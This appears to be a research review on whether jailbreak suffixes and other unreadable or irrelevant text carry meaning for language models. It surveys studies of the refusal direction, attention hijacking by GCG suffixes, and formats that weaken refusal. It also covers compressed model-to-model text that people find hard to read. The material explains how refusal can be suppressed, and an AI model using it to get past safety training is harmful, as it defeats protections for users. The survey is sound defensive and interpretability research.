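Chen and colleagues' experiments with shuffled working suggest that recent models can find useful content in jumbled text, and that in mathematics most of it is in the numbers. Removing every letter from the working lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, while hiding the digits lowered it to zero. The words mattered more for graduate-level science questions, where shuffled working gave the three models about 40% to 70% of the benefit of intact working.

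Word order can affect a model's accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) tested this by rearranging Hindi translations of GSM8K problems. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 56.6% to 25.4%, and GPT-OSS-20B's from 84.0% to 73.6%. Qwen3-30B lost less than 4 points, though its results varied considerably between rearrangements. A low score on shuffled text can therefore be partly due to unfamiliar order rather than lost information. If the search restores familiar phrases, that alone could explain some of its advantage over shuffled words.

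*Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* is the closest test of unreadable but usable text, and it includes Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, a model wrote the compressed texts, so they provide little evidence about what a token search can produce.

### Whether the result covers jailbreak suffixes

Duan and colleagues introduce their work with jailbreak prompts, and NUS Computing presents the result as showing that such prompts "aren't flukes". The experiments don't support that conclusion about jailbreak prompts, because the strings tested came from a search with a different goal.

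A search that rewards translation starts with the words of a sentence and scores lower when it removes a clue to one of them, so it keeps strings that models can translate. The standard GCG search has no original sentence to preserve and rewards only the opening of a compliant reply, so nothing pushes it toward content that a model could restate. Some suffixes may have such content anyway, like the one with a nearly grammatical instruction that Zou and colleagues described. But Duan and colleagues' success rates don't show how common this is, because their search selected for strings that models can translate.

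Their method could be applied to the suffixes. Researchers could give a model a suffix without the request and ask what instruction, if any, it contains. They could ask the same about shuffled versions of the suffix and about strings of similar tokens that failed as attacks. If the model described the working suffixes more consistently than the failures, and its descriptions fitted what the suffixes do, that would be evidence that it can recover their meaning.

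## What jailbreak suffixes do inside a model

There are two broad accounts of how a jailbreak suffix gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The suffix may work as an instruction that the model follows, such as "comply" or "answer in numbered steps". Or it may convey nothing and only stop the refusal from starting. The answer would be the same under both accounts, so researchers have looked for differences in the activations.

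All the suffix experiments below used open models with at most 13 billion parameters. The newest of these models, Qwen3-8B, dates from 2025.

### The refusal direction

Much of this research builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found, in each one, a single direction in the activations that controls whether the model refuses. A direction here is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the thousands of numbers that a model computes at each token.

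To find it, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activations near the end of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

r = (average over harmful requests) − (average over harmless requests)

If a model had only two activations per token, and they averaged (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference would be (2, 0). Scaling this to a length of 1 gives the refusal direction, (1, 0), so a request's refusal component is just its first activation. That component is 3.2 for a request with activations of (3.2, 1) and 0.9 for one with (0.9, 5). In a real model, the direction mixes all the activations, but the calculation is the same.

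A difference between averages might only reflect the topics of the harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues ruled this out by changing the activations directly. Erasing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted such a direction from Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Qwen3-8B and checked it with the same two kinds of intervention.

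*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a different direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear requests or of tasks the model can't do. However, steering a model along any of these directions led to much the same trade-off, in which a model that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones.

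*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes further findings from 2025 that a whole family of directions can control refusal, and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse, at a different token. A jailbreak may therefore suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, and suffixes might work this way too.

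### What a suffix does to the refusal direction

A suffix comes after the request in the prompt, so it cannot change the model's activations on the request itself. Arditi points out that the refusal direction is strong over the words of a harmful request, with or without a suffix. Arditi and colleagues conclude that suffixes keep the direction from spreading to later tokens, including the ones where the reply begins.

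Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured how closely the activations at the end of a prompt lined up with the refusal direction in four chat models released between 2023 and 2024. The activations lined up most closely for harmful requests without a suffix. Adding the three least successful suffixes made little difference, while adding the three most successful ones made the activations line up much less closely.

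Both accounts predict this result, because any change to a prompt that makes refusal less likely should weaken the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, whether the change is an instruction, an explanation or noise.

### How a suffix displaces the request

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced how a suffix affects the reply. They used GCG to find 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, running each search on a single request, and tested the suffixes on 741 harmful requests.

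A token can draw information from earlier tokens only through attention, so blocking attention between two parts of a prompt cuts the link between them. The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked one link at a time. The most important link ran from the suffix to the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and cutting it almost always made the jailbreaks fail. Cutting the direct link from the suffix to the reply's opening words stopped them only occasionally.

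This experiment also tests an idea from *Jailbroken* that a suffix may only need to make a model begin its reply by agreeing. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote the agreeing words into the reply themselves and then cut the link to the markers. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed. In some other failed attacks, the model began with "Sure" and then refused. So the suffixes do more than produce the first few words, at least on this model.

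The researchers then did the reverse with 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same request, but only one had a suffix that worked. When they copied the attention output at the markers from the successful prompt into the failed one, most of the failed jailbreaks worked. Nearly everything a suffix contributes to a jailbreak therefore seems to pass through a few tokens.

To measure how much each part of a prompt contributes at the last of these markers, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score:

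D = (Y_part · Y) / ‖Y‖²

Y is the total that attention adds to the activations at that marker in one layer, and Y_part is what one part of the prompt contributes to that total. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖Y‖² is the sum of Y's squared entries. Suppose the request contributes (1, 1) and the suffix contributes (3, −1), so Y is (4, 0). The suffix then scores 12/16, or 0.75, and the request scores 4/16, or 0.25. The scores of all the parts add up to 1.

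In the paper's layer-by-layer example with a successful GCG suffix, the harmful request's contribution began to fade at about layer 7, and the suffix dominated the marker from about layer 15 onwards. A row of exclamation marks in place of the suffix had neither effect.

The researchers also compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of text added to the same 30 harmful requests: random characters or words, an irrelevant passage such as a historical fact, a formatting instruction, an instruction to begin the reply with something harmless, such as a greeting, and a handwritten jailbreak. The GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other kind.

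A high dominance score doesn't show that a suffix lacks content. The formatting instruction has content, and it has a dominance score too. The score measures the size of a contribution in the direction of the total, so a clear instruction and noise could score the same. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open which directions the suffixes amplify, and how these relate to the directions that other researchers have linked to harmfulness.

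The comparison with the handwritten jailbreak is more informative, because that jailbreak is an English instruction to cooperate, yet it displaces the request less than GCG suffixes do. If a GCG suffix were just a garbled version of the same instruction, there would be no obvious reason for it to displace the request more. This favours the disruption account, though a search that scores only the result might also find a far more forceful way to give an instruction than a person would.

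The request still affects the reply, since a successful jailbreak answers the particular question. The dominance score covers only the last marker before the reply, and the tokens of the reply can draw on the request directly. The suffix seems to displace the request mainly at the point that determines whether the model refuses.

### Dominance and suffixes that work on many requests

Most of the 1,200 suffixes worked on more than 2% of the harmful requests, although each was found using only one request. The best worked on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this breadth "universality", and they wanted to know whether the more universal suffixes were also more dominant.

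Across 350 suffixes, a suffix's dominance score, averaged over 30 requests, correlated with its success rate on the full set most strongly in the later middle layers. The rank correlation reached 0.55 in layer 20, with a 95% interval of 0.47 to 0.62. There was no correlation in the first and last layers. Even the layer 20 correlation is moderate, and leaves about 70% of the variation in the suffixes' ranks unexplained.

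The researchers repeated the analysis using only prompts that the model had refused, because a model's activations might change once it is about to comply, and successful jailbreaks alone could then have produced the correlation. The more universal suffixes still dominated more, so their dominance is not just a side effect of compliance.

### Reducing dominance as a defence

If jailbreaks depend on unusually strong contributions from a few tokens, weakening those contributions should stop many jailbreaks. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on three models. Their defence ranks the contributions from the user's message to the markers by attention weight and scales the top 1% down to a tenth of their original size. It needs no further training and works without identifying which part of the message is a suffix.

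The table gives percentages before and after the defense. The researchers put together the set of 1,500 attacks so that about 60% succeeded on each undefended model. MMLU and AlpacaEval measure how well the models handle ordinary tasks.

| Model | Successful attacks | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 56.7 → 55.7 | 65.6 → 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 57.5 → 56.9 | 35.2 → 34.2 |
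| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 |

The paper's text reports a 2.5- to 10-fold reduction, but the figures in the table give a 2.5- to 6.4-fold reduction. The attacks also came from searches on undefended models, so the results probably overstate how well the defence works.

The small losses on ordinary tasks are as relevant to the question of meaning as the drop in attacks. The models still followed readable instructions almost as well as before, even though the defence also weakened the strongest contributions from those instructions. The suffixes evidently depend much more on a few very strong contributions than ordinary instructions do. Testing a formatting instruction under the same defence would give a cleaner comparison, because researchers could check whether the model still obeyed it.

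### Why a suffix transfers from one request to another

If a suffix contains a message about the request it was made for, it should work best on similar requests. A suffix made for one question about fraud should work better on other questions about fraud than on questions about weapons. Ball and colleagues tested this as part of a large statistical study of transfer, using Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each model, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions and tried every suffix on the 99 other questions, which gave 990,000 combinations.

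They measured two effects of a suffix on the activations at the end of a prompt. Suffix push is the drop in the refusal component, and orthogonal shift is the size of the change in everything else. In the imaginary model with two activations, a suffix might move a request from (3.2, 1) to (1.2, 4). The suffix push is then 3.2 − 1.2 = 2, and the orthogonal shift is 4 − 1 = 3.

The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each measure predicts success, accounting for the fact that some requests are easier to jailbreak and some suffixes are stronger. The table converts their coefficients into odds ratios, which show how many times higher or lower the odds of success are when a measure rises by one standard deviation. A value of 1 would mean no effect.

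| Measure | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 13.3 | 17.6 | 35.2 | 3.6 |
| Orthogonal shift | 4.2 | 1.1 | 12.7 | 2.9 |
| Similarity of the two requests | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

On Llama 3.2, for example, a combination with a 5% chance of success would have a 16% chance if the push were one standard deviation larger.

The similarity figures come from the models' own activations. When a separate program measured similarity in meaning, the effect was even smaller, and similarity never explained more than 5% of the variation in success. The suffixes therefore seem to contain little that is specific to the requests used in the search, but they could still contain a general instruction to comply, which would suit every request equally well. All the questions were harmful, so the study can't show whether a suffix behaves differently with a completely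 different sort of request.

Ball and colleagues combined the measures in one statistical model, along with how strongly each request activated the refusal direction without the suffix. The suffix's push away from the refusal direction had the largest effect on attack success for every language model except Vicuna, where the request's initial activation of that direction mattered most. The shift orthogonal to the refusal direction lost most of its importance in the combined analysis. A larger shift was associated with more success on Qwen and Llama 3.2 but less on Vicuna and Llama 2.

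Any further content in a suffix should appear in the orthogonal shift. A suffix that conveyed "answer in French" as well as "comply" would have to change activations unrelated to refusal. The weak and inconsistent results suggest that such content, if it exists, does little to help the attack. But the orthogonal shift measures only how far the activations move, not in which direction. Two suffixes could have the same shift, one because it conveys "answer in French" and the other because it is confusing.

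Results between models were less clear. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse, and the push again predicted which ones worked. Too few suffixes found on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 to show any significant effect.

These figures also don't establish that the push causes the jailbreak. Ball and colleagues measured the push at the end of the prompt, when the model has already computed much of what decides the first word of its reply. A large push and a successful jailbreak may therefore partly be the same event, measured once inside the model and once in its output. The intervention by Arditi and colleagues shows that changing the refusal direction changes the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show which property of the suffix produces the push.

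Ball and colleagues intervened on the requests by having Vicuna reword each question ten times, which changed how strongly the question activated the refusal direction. They then checked whether the suffixes succeeded more or less often. Success fell as the refusal component rose, as expected, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Both are statistically significant, but they account for only about 0.6% and 3% of the variation. Rewording a question changes much besides its refusal component, so this is weak support for a causal effect.

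### Suffixes made from harmless data

The best evidence for the content account comes from suffixes that nobody designed as attacks. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 harmless requests and had Llama 2 rewrite the answers in a fixed style, as poems in one version of the dataset and as structured, point-by-point answers in the other. They then searched for a single suffix that would make a model answer any of the requests in a given style.

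They tried each suffix on 500 other harmless requests to see whether the model adopted the style, and on 520 harmful ones to see whether it still refused. The table shows the percentages, as judged by GPT-4, for suffixes made of real tokens.

| Suffix | Model | Harmless requests answered in the style | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | Llama 2 7B | 88.4 | 0.0 |
| Structure | Llama 2 7B | 87.0 | 67.8 |
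| Poem | Mistral 7B | 77.0 | 66.8 |
| Structure | Mistral 7B | 88.4 | 88.3 |

The structure suffix weakened Llama 2's refusals even though the search used only harmless questions and answers. People can name the suffix's effect, and it carries over to requests outside the search. The results on Mistral are harder to interpret because the researchers describe that model as only weakly trained to refuse.

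On Llama 2, the poem suffix controlled the style of the answers as reliably as the structure suffix did, but the model still refused harmful requests. So a suffix can steer a model without disrupting refusal, and a high rate of control on harmless requests doesn't predict success as a jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast on Llama 3 8B when they used vectors that match no real tokens. The model answered 5.4% of the harmful requests with the poem version and 93.6% with the structure version.

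A list may weaken refusal because of how it begins. A reply that opens with "1." has already started to answer, much like one that opens with "Sure". Few refusals are written as numbered points, whereas a refusal can easily be written as a poem. If this is right, the suffix conveys a format, and the loss of refusal is a side effect of that format.

An experiment without suffixes also supports this. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on the structured answers, it answered 80.4% of harmful requests, compared with 14.2% after fine-tuning on the poems and 20.2% after fine-tuning on ordinary harmless answers. The format itself seems to matter, whether it comes from a suffix or from training. The simplest remaining test would be to ask for a numbered list in plain English and see whether refusals fall as much as they do with the suffix.

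Zhao and colleagues also searched for suffixes using harmful requests and answers, as an attacker would, and then added these suffixes to harmless requests. Some of them imposed a style. One made Llama 2 answer 78.6% of harmless requests in bullet points. Two others, which were vectors rather than real tokens, made its answers repetitive or made them look like programs in BASIC, an old programming language, in 54% to 63% of cases.

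These examples show that some jailbreak suffixes have an effect people can describe, but not how many do. The researchers looked for suffixes whose outputs had a visible style, and they acknowledge that others had none they could recognize. The bullet points may also come from the data. If many of the harmful answers were lists, a search for suffixes that reproduce those answers would favor suffixes that produce lists.

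Researchers can use these suffixes to test whether a suffix with a known effect can dominate a prompt as a GCG suffix does. Zhao and colleagues recorded the final activations for a request alone, a suffix alone and the two together, then calculated how strongly the combined activations correlated with those of each part. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of activations rise and fall together exactly. The figures are examples from the paper, and the poem and structure suffixes here are the vector versions.

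| Suffix | Correlation with the request alone | Correlation with the suffix alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exclamation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Poem | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Structure | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| GCG | 0.57 | 0.73 |

By this measure, the structure suffix overrides the request slightly more than the GCG suffix does, although on harmless requests it simply produces an orderly answer. A suffix can therefore dominate the request and still have meaningful content. One weakness of the measure is that the final activations determine the next token, so two prompts that both lead the model to write "1." will look alike even if they have little else in common.

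### Shifts towards concepts with names

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) tried to describe in words what GCG suffixes do to activations. They began with 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts related to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. For each concept pair, language models wrote 1,000 pairs of short stories. The two stories in each pair shared a setting but illustrated opposite concepts. The difference between the average activations for the two sets of stories gave a direction for the concept pair, just as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests gives the refusal direction.

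For every pair, the researchers found at least one passage outside the stories, in ordinary conversations and web pages, where the direction picked out the intended concept. Adding a direction to a model's activations also made its answers express that concept.

The researchers then compared activations in Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B at the last marker before the reply, with and without a GCG suffix. The suffixes moved the activations towards concepts such as generating harmful content, disclosing secrets and pursuing a substitute for the real goal. On Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling a request written in cipher.

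That last result is consistent with the content account, because a model that treated the suffix as a coded instruction and carried it out might show this shift. The idea isn't far-fetched, since GPT-4 could read and answer requests in Base64.

However, the way the researchers made the directions suggests a simpler explanation. Both stories in a pair start from the same setting, presumably including a coded request, and differ in how the character responds. Subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, including the code, and may leave mostly the difference between going along with a dubious request and not doing so. A suffix that only weakened refusal would then shift the activations towards "fulfilling a ciphered request" even if the model didn't treat anything as a cipher.

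The directions for the other concepts may also overlap with the refusal direction, since generating harmful content and disclosing secrets are both things a safety-trained model would normally decline to do. The researchers also chose all 1,036 pairs for their relevance to safety and reported the largest shifts, so almost any large change in the activations would get a safety-related name. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a strong reading may come from a nearby or correlated direction, so their readings are evidence for a concept but not proof that it alone is active.

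They also tested whether the shifts matter to the attack by pushing the activations in the opposite direction. The table shows average scores for harmful replies, from 0 to 1. The last column is a control in which they pushed equally hard in a random direction.

| Model | Attack alone | Pushed back along the concepts | Pushed in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
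| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |

The random push, which measures the effect of disturbing the model at all, accounts for about a third of the reduction on Qwen3-8B and only about 6% on Llama 3.1 8B. The rest depends on the chosen directions. Pushing back also didn't make the models refuse more harmless requests. Safety refusals stayed between 0% and 0.6%, so the method may be useful as a defence.

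The concept directions are clearly related to whether the model complies, but that would also be true if they were the refusal direction under other names, which would be easy to check by comparing them. It would be just as useful to take the same readings for nonsense strings that fail as attacks. If those strings also shifted Qwen3-8B towards fulfilling ciphered requests, the shift would be a reaction to strange text. If only successful suffixes did so, and the shift remained after removing the refusal direction from the activations, the case that the suffixes carry a coded instruction would be much stronger.

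### Whether a suffix can instruct and disrupt at once

The two accounts are compatible. The structure suffix gets Llama 2 to write lists, as an instruction could, and also stops it from refusing. Someone would probably call the suffix a disruption after examining only the refusal direction, but a formatting instruction after seeing only the answers to harmless requests.

For ordinary GCG suffixes, the evidence for disruption is stronger than the evidence for content. The evidence for disruption comes mostly from experiments in which researchers cut a link or weakened a contribution and the attack failed. It covers more than a thousand suffixes on the main model. The evidence for content comes from a few suffixes with visible styles and from concept readings that have a simpler explanation. But disruption is also easier to confirm, because every successful jailbreak has to overcome refusal,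 whatever else the suffix does.

None of these experiments tests recovery or correspondence. The structure suffix would be a good first case because its effect is known. If a model can recover the suffix's meaning, it should mention lists when asked what the suffix means. To test correspondence, researchers could look for a small edit to the suffix that changes numbered points to bullet points without changing the rest of the answer. A suffix that passed either test would carry usable meaning, even if it also displaced the request.

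## Unreadable text written by models, and readable prompts unrelated to the task

Readability, probability and content are different properties of a text, although ordinary prose has all three and random tokens have none. A phone number, for example, is readable and tells people how to reach someone, but nobody could predict its digits. Two studies from 2026 separate the three properties more thoroughly. In one, models wrote compressed text that other models can use but people struggle to read. In the other, readable prompts changed models' answers to questions that the prompts never mentioned.

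### Text that models compress for other models

In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, researchers asked a model for the shortest possible version of a document, written for "another equally intelligent LLM". They told it to ignore the grammar of any one language, pick the most informative words from all languages, and replace connecting words with symbols or emoji. They also told it to keep every detail and make the result understandable without a codebook. They call this kind of text BabelTele.

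One example condenses a Chinese court judgment about the late registration of a flat. The text mixes Chinese, English, emoji and the Greek letters π and Δ, which American lawyers use as shorthand for plaintiff and defendant. It includes "Base 368636*4.75%BankRate" and "Cap 3y pre-suit=>52531". Three years' interest at 4.75% on a price of 368,636 yuan is 52,531 yuan, so the compressed text kept both the numbers and the relation between them.

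According to the paper's abstract, BabelTele keeps 99.5% "semantic fidelity" at 27.9% of the original length. Fidelity is a model's accuracy on questions about a text when it has the compressed version, divided by its accuracy when it has the original. The abstract doesn't name the experiment behind these figures, but 99.5% matches the best result in a test with 214 questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Claude answered 94.86% correctly from the originals and 94.39%, one question fewer, from the compressed versions, whether GPT-5.4 or Claude itself had compressed them.

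Each of the six models in this test read every model's texts, including its own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with a column for each writer.

| Reader | Original | GPT | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek | Qwen | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 94 | 93 | 91 | 83 | 83 | 76 | 71 |
| Claude | 95 | 94 | 94 | 84 | 85 | 81 | 77 |
| Gemini | 97 | 93 | 93 | 88 | 88 | 86 | 77 |
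| DeepSeek | 94 | 90 | 90 | 83 | 79 | 79 | 70 |
| Qwen | 94 | 93 | 87 | 84 | 78 | 74 | 70 |
| Kimi | 93 | 89 | 90 | 79 | 80 | 72 | 69 |

Fidelity averages about 88% across all 36 combinations, so the headline figure is the best case. Even the average is somewhat inflated, because guessing among four options would get 25% right. Kimi scored 69% on its own texts and 93% on the originals, a fidelity of 74%. Subtracting the 25% from both scores lowers that to 64%.

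The choice of writer affected scores more than the choice of reader. Switching writers changed a reader's score by at most 16 to 22 points, depending on the reader, while switching readers changed the score on a writer's texts by at most 5 to 14 points, depending on the writer. Some writers may have scored lower because they cut more. In a separate test on longer documents, GPT-5.4 removed roughly 75% of the text, Gemini 3.1 Pro removed more than 95%, and the others removed 80% to 90%. But every reader did better with Gemini's texts than with Kimi's, so length can't be the whole explanation.

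Models seem to read BabelTele through a shared knowledge of ordinary words, symbols and notation, rather than a private code. If it were a private code, each model should be the best reader of its own texts, but Kimi was the worst reader of its own, and Qwen did much better with GPT's texts than with its own. Bigger models weren't consistently better at reading BabelTele. When five Qwen models with 14 billion to 397 billion parameters read Gemini's texts, their scores fell by 11 to 15 points, with no steady trend by size.

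### Improbable text that carries content

On Llama-3-8B, average perplexity was 9.63 for ten original passages, 11.32 for readable summaries and 176.60 for the compressed BabelTele versions. On all eight models in this test, the BabelTele versions had 14 to 22 times the perplexity of the originals.

Good compression should raise perplexity, because the words that are safest to leave out are the ones a reader could have predicted. The base-2 logarithms of the perplexities give about 3.3 bits of information per token for the originals and 7.5 for BabelTele. A text with 27.9% as many tokens would then contain a little under two thirds as many bits. This estimate is rough, because the perplexity and length figures may describe different texts. It suggests that BabelTele keeps much more information than its length implies, although the compression probably isn't lossless, which is what the prompt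 asked for.

The finding that people answer less accurately from the compressed text, while a model can still use it, comes from three questions on each of those ten passages. The people were paid university students, and the model was Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only thirty questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of more than 5 points. Gemini had also written the compressed texts, although the larger test shows that a model can use compressed text it didn't write. The comparison also depends on which languages the students knew, since someone who reads Chinese and German may find a passage in Chinese, German and legal notation tedious rather than unreadable.

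The evidence that BabelTele carries usable meaning is nevertheless strong. The writers hadn't seen the questions, so they couldn't hide the answers in the text, and the readers had to use it to answer questions it wasn't written for. That meets the standard of recovery. The researchers didn't test the models without a passage, so some answers may have come from a model's earlier knowledge or from clues in the options. But that can't explain why the same readers, on the same questions, averaged 92% with GPT's texts and 72% with Kimi's.

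Models sometimes reasoned longer when reading the compressed text. DeepSeek used an average of 473 tokens of reasoning per answer with the original passages and 2,493 with Kimi's versions. The researchers think the extra reasoning more likely came from evidence being missing or hard to find than from DeepSeek translating the text into English first, because ordinary summaries and a method that only deletes words also lengthened the reasoning.

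A model can evidently use BabelTele text without trouble, but plain English of about the same length often seems to work nearly as well. In a test on long conversations, Gemini answered 64.8% of questions correctly from the original text, 62.5% from BabelTele, and 61.1% from ordinary summaries with almost the same number of tokens as BabelTele. BabelTele's advantage over summaries was clearer when the text was compressed more, especially for records of meetings.

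BabelTele provides little evidence about strings found by gradient search. A model that compresses a document starts with a message and chooses symbols that other models can already interpret, whereas a GCG string may not encode any message. Cherepanova and Zou's gibberish prompts were also far more improbable than BabelTele's text. If the perplexity figures they report are logarithms, their prompts had a perplexity hundreds of times higher on a similar model.

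A search can still produce text that uses one of BabelTele's techniques when its objective rewards keeping the content, as the foreign words in Duan and colleagues' strings show. BabelTele shows that a string can carry meaning for a model even when the model assigns it a low probability.

### Readable prompts that never mention the task

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for readable prompts that seem useless but would still improve a model's answers. The best prompt they found for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on school mathematics cast the model as an archivist who burns a scroll until only one symbol survives.

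A language model wrote 24 candidate prompts for each test. Its instructions banned any mention of the subject and discouraged words such as "correct", "precise" and "verify". A filter rejected candidates containing forbidden words, which for mathematics included "number", "equation" and "calculate". The researchers tried the remaining prompts on training questions, kept the best five and had the model write 24 variations on them. After three rounds, they chose the prompt that did best on a second set of questions and measured its accuracy on a third. The search needed only the models' answers, not their gradients or activations.

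The table shows average accuracy over seven tests, in percent. PromptWizard is a program that optimizes a prompt for a particular task, and its prompts are allowed to mention that task. The general prompts are standard instructions such as "think step by step", and the table gives the one with the highest average for each model.

| Model | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
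| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.84 | 39.61 | 42.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.91 | 34.12 | 37.70 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.40 | 58.13 | 57.77 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.07 | 67.99 | 73.24 |

The irrelevant prompts did best only on Qwen3.5-27B. On each of the three smaller models, either PromptWizard or a general prompt did slightly better. Still, it is surprising that a story about a burning scroll can compete with instructions designed for the task.

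These prompts may work because they also contain a useful instruction. The one about the scroll tells the model to use few words and to end with "Final answer:". The researchers cut off every reply at 256 tokens, roughly 200 English words, so a model that explains its reasoning at length could run out of room before it answered. On GSM8K, the set of school problems, Qwen3.5-27B scored 92% with the scroll prompt, 83% when told to think step by step, and 54% with a general prompt to consider the underlying principles first. The paper doesn't report how many replies reached the limit.

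A second search makes this explanation more likely. Batorski and colleagues looked for one prompt per model that would work on all seven tests. The best one for Qwen3.5-27B describes a filter that "removes all conversational elements, context, and justification" and asks for the raw result alone, with no mention of a scroll or archivist. It averaged 73.26%, the same as the separate prompts for each test. The prompt doesn't mention any school subject, but it plainly tells the model how to answer. The researchers' relevance check would miss this, because it measured how similar the prompts were to descriptions of the tasks. An instruction such as "Give only the letter" is useful to someone taking a medical exam under a word limit, even though it has little in common with a description of the exam.

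### Replacing the story with gibberish

Batorski and colleagues also ran the search with prompts made mostly of nonsense such as "n%r'1z" and "q9&1!x". These prompts kept a few English words, including "No extra text", "One char" and an instruction to finish with the letter of the chosen option. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3.5-27B's replies that met each goal on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The first column gives results for the best general prompt when the goal is correct answers, and for a direct command such as "Always pick the first answer" when it is one of the other goals.

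| Goal | Ordinary prompt | Readable but irrelevant | Mostly gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41.11 | 54.44 | 55.19 |
| Wrong answer | 71.10 | 72.22 | 63.33 |
| Option A | 92.20 | 99.73 | 56.67 |

Gibberish did as well as a readable story at producing correct answers. The scores imply a test of about 90 questions, so they differ by less than one question. This suggests that the story contributed nothing and that the gain came from what both kinds of prompt had in common, including the request for a short reply in a fixed format. Someone who saw only the readable prompt and the improved score might have attributed the gain to the archivist in the story.

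The story that steered models towards option A, the first answer, does contain a fairly clear hint. It describes a cave in which only the first breath is visible and says "the first one is the only presence felt". Replacing the story with gibberish lowered the rate from nearly 100% to 57%, so the model does seem to have used the story's meaning in this case. Although the story was irrelevant to the science in the questions, it was relevant to the behaviour that the researchers were measuring.

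The results for wrong answers are less impressive than they look, because GPQA has four options per question and guessing gives a wrong answer 75% of the time. A prompt that makes Qwen3.5-27B wrong 72% of the time has probably stopped it from using its knowledge. To be wrong much more often than chance, the model would have to identify the right answer and avoid it. OpenBookQA, an easier science test on which the same model normally gets more than 90% right, provides better evidence of this. The irrelevant prompts made the model wrong 81% of the time there, compared with 92% for a direct command.

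Vaguer hints often failed. One prompt, meant to elicit prime numbers as answers to school problems, requested a conclusion that "cannot be arranged in rows". Qwen3.5-27B gave a prime 15% of the time with the irrelevant prompts and 66% of the time when told directly to give one.

Batorski and colleagues report that the prompts transfer poorly between models and between tests. For example, OLMo scored 90% on GSM8K with the prompt found for it on that test, but 14% with the prompt found on a medical exam. Prompts for multiple-choice tests normally end by asking for a letter, while GSM8K answers are numbers, so the low score may show that the model followed the prompt.

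Prompts transferred between models better than the raw scores suggest. The researchers gave OLMo's prompts to the two smallest models, which are weaker at every task, so the fair comparison is with the prompts found for those models themselves. On the same three tests, OLMo's prompts scored 1 to 5 points lower than those prompts in five of the six cases, and 15 points lower in the sixth.

### Effects from text with nothing relevant to convey

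A more basic question is how much a text can change a model's answers when it contains no hint, format or instruction. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of invented words, made of random letters, in front of exam questions. Average accuracy barely moved for most models. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-5.5 gained 0.3 points and GPT-5.4 lost 2.1. Individual questions moved much more, so the researchers measured instability:

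Instability = (1/N) × Σ |Δᵢ|

Here Δᵢ is the change in accuracy on question i, and N is the number of questions. If the nonsense raises accuracy on one question from 60% to 80% and lowers it on another from 60% to 40%, the average change is zero and the instability is 20 points. The researchers asked each question 20 times with the nonsense and 20 times without it, and subtracted the instability that chance alone would produce.

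The remaining drop in accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 2.4 points for GPT-5.5, 4.6 for GPT-5.4 and 8.3 for Mistral-Large-3. On the most affected 10% of questions, accuracy fell by 10, 26 and 47 points respectively. The invented words can't have given a model any information about the questions, so they affected its output without conveying content. The models in this test used little or no step-by-step reasoning, and more reasoning partly reduced the effect. Shorter nonsense also tended to have less effect, so these figures probably overstate the effect of a string of 20 random tokens.

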